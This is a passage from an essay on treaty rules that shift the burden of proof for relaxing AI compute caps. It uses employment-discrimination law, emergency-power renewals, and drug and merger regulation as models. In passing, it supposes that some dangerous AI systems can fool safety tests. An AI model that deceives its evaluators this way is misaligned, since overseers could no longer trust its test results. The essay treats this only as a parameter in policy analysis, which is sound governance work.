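A treaty can divide the burden of proof between the two sides. Members could make each side prove something in turn, move the burden gradually from one side to the other, or demand less proof for some steps than for others. They could also grant permission early and make it easy to withdraw.

### A burden that changes hands

American courts have used a shifting burden in employment discrimination cases for more than 50 years. They call it the *McDonnell Douglas* framework, after a 1973 case in which an aircraft maker had refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic who had taken part in a civil rights protest that blocked roads to its factory. Employees rarely have direct proof of an employer's motives, so the framework lets them start with less. In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court set out the three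 steps:

1. The employee shows that she was qualified for an available job and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for rejecting her.
3. The employee has a chance to show that this reason was a pretext.

The first step is meant to be easy for the employee. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer that stays silent at the second step loses, but an employer that gives a reason does not have to prove it. A lower court had required proof because it feared that employers would invent respectable reasons. The Supreme Court answered that the reason must be clear and specific enough for the employee to attack, that employers would want to support it with facts anyway, and that the employee could use the government's investigation files (judgment reproduced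 by FindLaw). Only the burden of production moves to the employer, while the employee bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

In a treaty, the state that wants a restriction relaxed would have to make its case first. Suppose Brazil asks to raise a cap to 10^25 FLOP and makes its initial showing with two test passes, which put the chance of danger at 0.55%. The United States opposes the request and must give a specific answer, or the cap rises. Citing "national security" would not be specific enough, but a study showing that 5% of dangerous systems can fool the test would be. Brazil would then have to bring the chance below 0.1% after accounting for that flaw, which it could not do by repeating the same test. If the reviewers could not decide whether the American study was right, the cap would stay. Members could instead place the burden of persuasion on the United States, and the cap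 would then rise if the reviewers remained unsure.

The main weakness is that reasons are easy to give. In a 1993 case about a halfway house, also on FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that an employee does not automatically win when the court disbelieves the employer's reason. Under a similar rule, a government could give a bad reason, lose the argument about it, and still keep the cap.

Looking for pretexts also works badly when motives are mixed. Justice Clarence Thomas complained in *Ames* that the framework makes employees prove that the employer's stated reason was false, although the law lets them win if discrimination was only part of the motive. Since a government that opposes a higher cap may also have mixed motives, treaty reviewers should ask only whether its stated reason is correct.

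Judges can also make the initial showing harder. Lower courts ruled against Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who said she had lost jobs to gay colleagues, because they required extra evidence from members of majority groups. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. A treaty could keep judges from adding similar requirements by stating exactly what counts as an initial showing.

American courts still disagree about how strictly to apply the steps. In December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that an employee's failure to disprove the employer's reason cannot by itself end her case, and that she can rely on the evidence as a whole, according to LexBlog's *McDonnell Douglas and the Convincing Mosaic* (2025). JD Supra's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas* reports that the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the framework the following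 month. Treaty reviewers would do well to use the steps to bring out evidence, then weigh all of it together.

### A presumption that weakens with time

Members could also make a cap harder to keep each time it comes up for renewal. South Africa's constitution does this with states of emergency, which end after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends them, for up to three months at a time. According to Acts Online, the first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%. In a chamber of 400, that means 201 votes the first time and 240 after that.

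A 15-member council might require six votes to keep a cap in year two, eight in year four, ten in year six and twelve in year eight. Members who want to keep the cap would have to call for renewal. They would not have to meet a fixed standard of proof, but they would have to persuade more colleagues each time. A divided council would renew the cap in the early years but let it lapse later.

The argument for this design is that supporters of a cap have had longer to gather evidence by year eight than by year two, so if they still cannot convince most of the council, their case may be weak. But the vote required to keep the cap rises even if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Four governments could end the cap in year eight, perhaps because all four had promising AI companies. States that want relaxation also have a reason to wait for the next vote instead of paying for tests.

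If training methods improved at the threefold rate given earlier, the cap would also be about 6,600 times looser in effect by year eight. The cap would therefore be easiest to end just when it covered the most capable models.

Governments can also get around renewal votes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa used a disaster law instead of a state of emergency, and a minister extended the measures a month at a time for about two years. In 2017, when France's emergency powers were about to expire, its parliament wrote several of them into permanent law, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* reports that for more than 40 years the US Congress ignored its duty to vote periodically on existing emergencies, which continued anyway. A treaty would need rules that a missed vote ends the cap and that a new restriction with the same effect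 does not restart the schedule.

Members could also freeze the schedule whenever reviewers found new evidence of danger. That would remove the worst defect, but it would give supporters of the cap a reason to present every minor finding as new evidence.

### Lighter burdens for reversible steps

Some information about a new activity becomes available only after it starts. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies this problem for activities that are costly to undo. A competition authority learns more about a merger by watching prices afterwards, but by then the companies may have closed factories and combined their staff. The authority must decide how much evidence to demand beforehand and whether to review the merger again later.

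The earlier formula gives a way to set the burden for each kind of step. Let K be the cost of a mistake after members have done what they can to reverse it. A step is worth taking if the chance of danger is below B/(B + K). With B at 1 and the same test as before, the results are:

| Cost of a mistake (K) | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 |
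| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Even a small doubt about whether members can reverse a step greatly raises the expected harm from a mistake. Suppose a mistake does 10 units of harm if members reverse it in time and 1,000 if they don't, and that they fail one time in ten. The average harm is then 109 units, so the step needs two passes instead of one.

The state seeking relaxation would first have to show whether the step it wanted was reversible. Larger training runs in inspected data centres might count as reversible if the models stayed there, but publishing a model or a training method would not. A treaty could let a reversible step go ahead once the chance of danger was below 1%, unless eight of the council's 15 members voted against it. An irreversible step might need a chance below 0.1% and 12 votes in favour. A deadlock in the council would therefore block irreversible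 steps but not reversible ones that met the 1% threshold.

Much of the argument would shift to which steps count as reversible. A developer would describe almost any step as reversible, and a rival would find some way in which it was not. The sensible default is to treat a step as irreversible until the applicant shows otherwise.

Small steps can also add up. Ten doublings would raise a cap from 10^24 to about 10^27 FLOP, though no single doubling would look drastic. By then, hospitals and companies might depend on the larger models, and no government would want to switch them off. A treaty could deal with this by applying the heavy burden whenever the cap reached ten times its level when members last applied that burden.

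### Permission that members can withdraw

Under provisional permission, members let an activity begin on moderate evidence and stop it if later evidence is bad. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, work out how strict each decision should be. A product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The company pays for tests before it sells the product, and everybody keeps learning from its use afterwards. The policy has three cut-offs for the probability that the product is good:

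- If the probability falls to a low level, the company gives up testing.
- If it rises to a high level, sales begin.
- If it later falls to a level between those two, the product comes off the market.

The cut-off for withdrawal is lower than the one for approval, so some products stay on sale that would not be approved if submitted today. This is reasonable in the model because a product in use brings benefits as well as new information, while testing costs money and brings only information.

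The model also includes liability, which makes the company pay while a harmful product is on sale. Without it, a company that earns the same from good and bad products would start selling at once and never stop. If the company receives all the benefits of a good product, making it pay for all the harm gives it the right incentives. If most of the benefits go to other people, the same liability discourages useful research. Henry and colleagues therefore find that when the benefits to others are large, society should drop liability and make both approval and withdrawal somewhat more lenient than they would be if the regulator controlled the research. When those benefits are smaller, they find that society should use the ideal cut-offs and some liability to discourage excessive testing.

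The model assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm it causes. Under that assumption, it seems to favour lenient approval and no liability for advanced AI, which might bring very large benefits to people other than its developers. The assumption is roughly true of aircraft. Authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, which prevented further crashes while the planes were grounded.

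An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fit in files that anyone with access can copy. If a developer publishes them, withdrawing approval later is too late. If the developer tries to keep them secret, whether withdrawal comes in time depends on how quickly the members act. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody steals or leaks the weights. Withdrawal would come too late in about 6% of cases if members took three months, 38% if they took two years, and 62% if they took four years, as the Food and Drug Administration did with Makena after its second trial failed.

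The harm may also come all at once. In the main version of the model, harm builds up for as long as the product is on sale, so stopping early prevents most of it. Henry and colleagues also consider sudden accidents, after which, they note, the harm is already done. Liability for that accident no longer gives the company a reason to withdraw the product, so the regulator has to order the withdrawal, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to do that.

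Provisional permission therefore suits models that stay in secure, inspected data centres and could cause only limited damage before somebody noticed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a more cautious sequence that would fit a treaty better. The regulator first decides whether to release the algorithm immediately or test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting. After a sandbox test, it decides whether to release the algorithm publicly or withdraw it. Members would then get much of their information before the weights could spread, as long as the sandbox contained the model.

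In a treaty, the state that wants relaxation would again have to make its case first. It might need to show that the chance of danger is below 1% and win eight votes to raise the cap for one year. After that, the old cap would return unless eight members voted to extend the permission, so a deadlock would favour restriction. Between votes, five members could suspend the permission if reviewers certified new evidence of danger. Without that condition, seven members who had lost the vote could suspend the permission the next day.

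This design fails if nobody looks for evidence of harm. Henry and colleagues point out that American drug regulators depend heavily on patchy reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and that aviation regulators rarely ground planes. A treaty would have to fund inspections before the first larger model began training.

### The same request under six rules

Suppose a state asks to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Researchers train a 10^25 FLOP model under an exemption, and it passes four independent tests, which puts the chance of danger at 0.03%. Eight members of the 15-member council want the higher cap. The other seven, including one major power, oppose it but offer no new evidence. No member has a veto. The table is also based on the assumption that the result holds for other developers' models, although real reviewers would want separate evidence of that.

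| Rule | Threshold and vote assumed | After four passes | Same votes, but no tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift only on proof of safety | Danger below 0.1%, and 10 votes to raise the cap | Stays at 10^24 | Stays at 10^24 |
| Lapse unless renewed | No threshold; 10 votes to keep the cap | Rises to 10^25 | Rises to 10^25 |
| Shifting burden | Danger below 1% at first, or below 0.1% if opponents give a specific answer; 10 votes to overrule the reviewers | Rises to 10^25 | Stays at 10^24 |
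| Weakening presumption | No threshold; 6 votes to keep the cap in year two, 8 in year four | Stays in year two, rises in year four | Stays in year two, rises in year four |
| Graded burden, models stay in inspected data centres | Danger below 1%; 8 votes to block | Rises to 10^25 | Stays at 10^24 |
| Graded burden, developers may publish models | Danger below 0.1%, and 12 votes to raise the cap | Stays at 10^24 | Stays at 10^24 |
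| Provisional permission | Danger below 1%, and 8 votes to raise the cap | Rises for one year | Stays at 10^24 |

The applicant meets every threshold in the table but is two votes short, so it loses under the rule that requires proof of safety. Under that rule, the voting requirement acts as a second standard of proof, which no test result can meet unless delegates change their minds.

The last column shows which rules make the outcome depend on evidence even when the delegates do not respond to it. A sunset clause and a weakening presumption give the same result whether the model passed four tests or none. Test results can change the outcome under the shifting burden and provisional permission, because reviewers must find that the evidence meets a threshold before the cap can rise.

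Now suppose the opponents produce evidence that 5% of dangerous systems can fool every test. Four passes then leave a 0.85% chance of danger. The shifting burden would keep the cap, because that is above 0.1%. Provisional permission would still raise the cap, as would the graded burden for models that stay in inspected data centres, because the chance is below 1%. Whether raising the cap is wise depends entirely on whether members could reverse the step in time.

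The major power's opposition does not change these results, since its vote counts like any other. If each major power could veto votes to raise the cap, the only result after four passes that would change is the one for provisional permission, which would fail. The cap could still rise under the sunset clause, the shifting burden, the weakening presumption and the lighter graded burden, because none of them requires a vote in favour.

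However, a major power that loses the decision might leave the treaty. Its threat to leave would not be entirely convincing, because a state that considers a cap of 10^25 FLOP too dangerous would gain little safety from having no cap. But if it mainly feared that its rivals would overtake it, it might well leave and train larger models itself. Members could reasonably accept a slower or temporary increase to keep it in the treaty, and they could offer one through provisional permission.

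### Who judges, who pays and who may ask

Each design requires judgments that the burden of proof cannot settle, such as whether an opponent's answer is good enough, whether a step is reversible, or whether new evidence justifies a suspension. Council delegates could make these judgments, but then the 8-to-7 split would decide the facts as well as the vote. Independent reviewers would be better, as long as neither side could block their appointment.

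The WTO's dispute rules are a useful model. If the parties to a dispute cannot agree on panel members within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. The panel's report then takes effect unless a party appeals or every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals, so a losing party can block a report by appealing. An AI treaty should therefore let the reviewers' finding stand if no appeal body is available.

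**The cost of evidence** falls on both sides when both have to prove something. A small country that opposed Brazil's request might have to pay for a study to respond to Brazil's tests. Henry and colleagues note that a regulator with unlimited funds could get the best result by subsidising tests instead of relaxing its standards. In practice, someone has to provide the money, companies may misstate their research costs, and the people distributing the money may have their own interests. Opening the agency's files to both sides would cost much less. American employees benefit from similar access when they use the government's investigation files to challenge an employer's stated reason.

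**The right to ask for a review** can decide the outcome before anyone considers the evidence. If only the leading states could ask, they might leave a freeze that profits them in place for years. If anyone could ask at any time, a dangerous system might eventually pass by luck. A dangerous system has a 0.16% chance of passing four tests in a row, so if developers submitted 100 such systems, the chance that at least one would pass all four is about 15%.

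Members could let any three states request a review, and let the agency open one itself when no government wanted to raise the question. They could require new evidence for a repeat request, but would need to word that condition more broadly than the one that kept New Zealand from reopening its case over French nuclear tests. The same right should apply to requests for a tighter cap, so that the question can be reopened on evidence that a model is dangerous as well as on evidence that it is safe.
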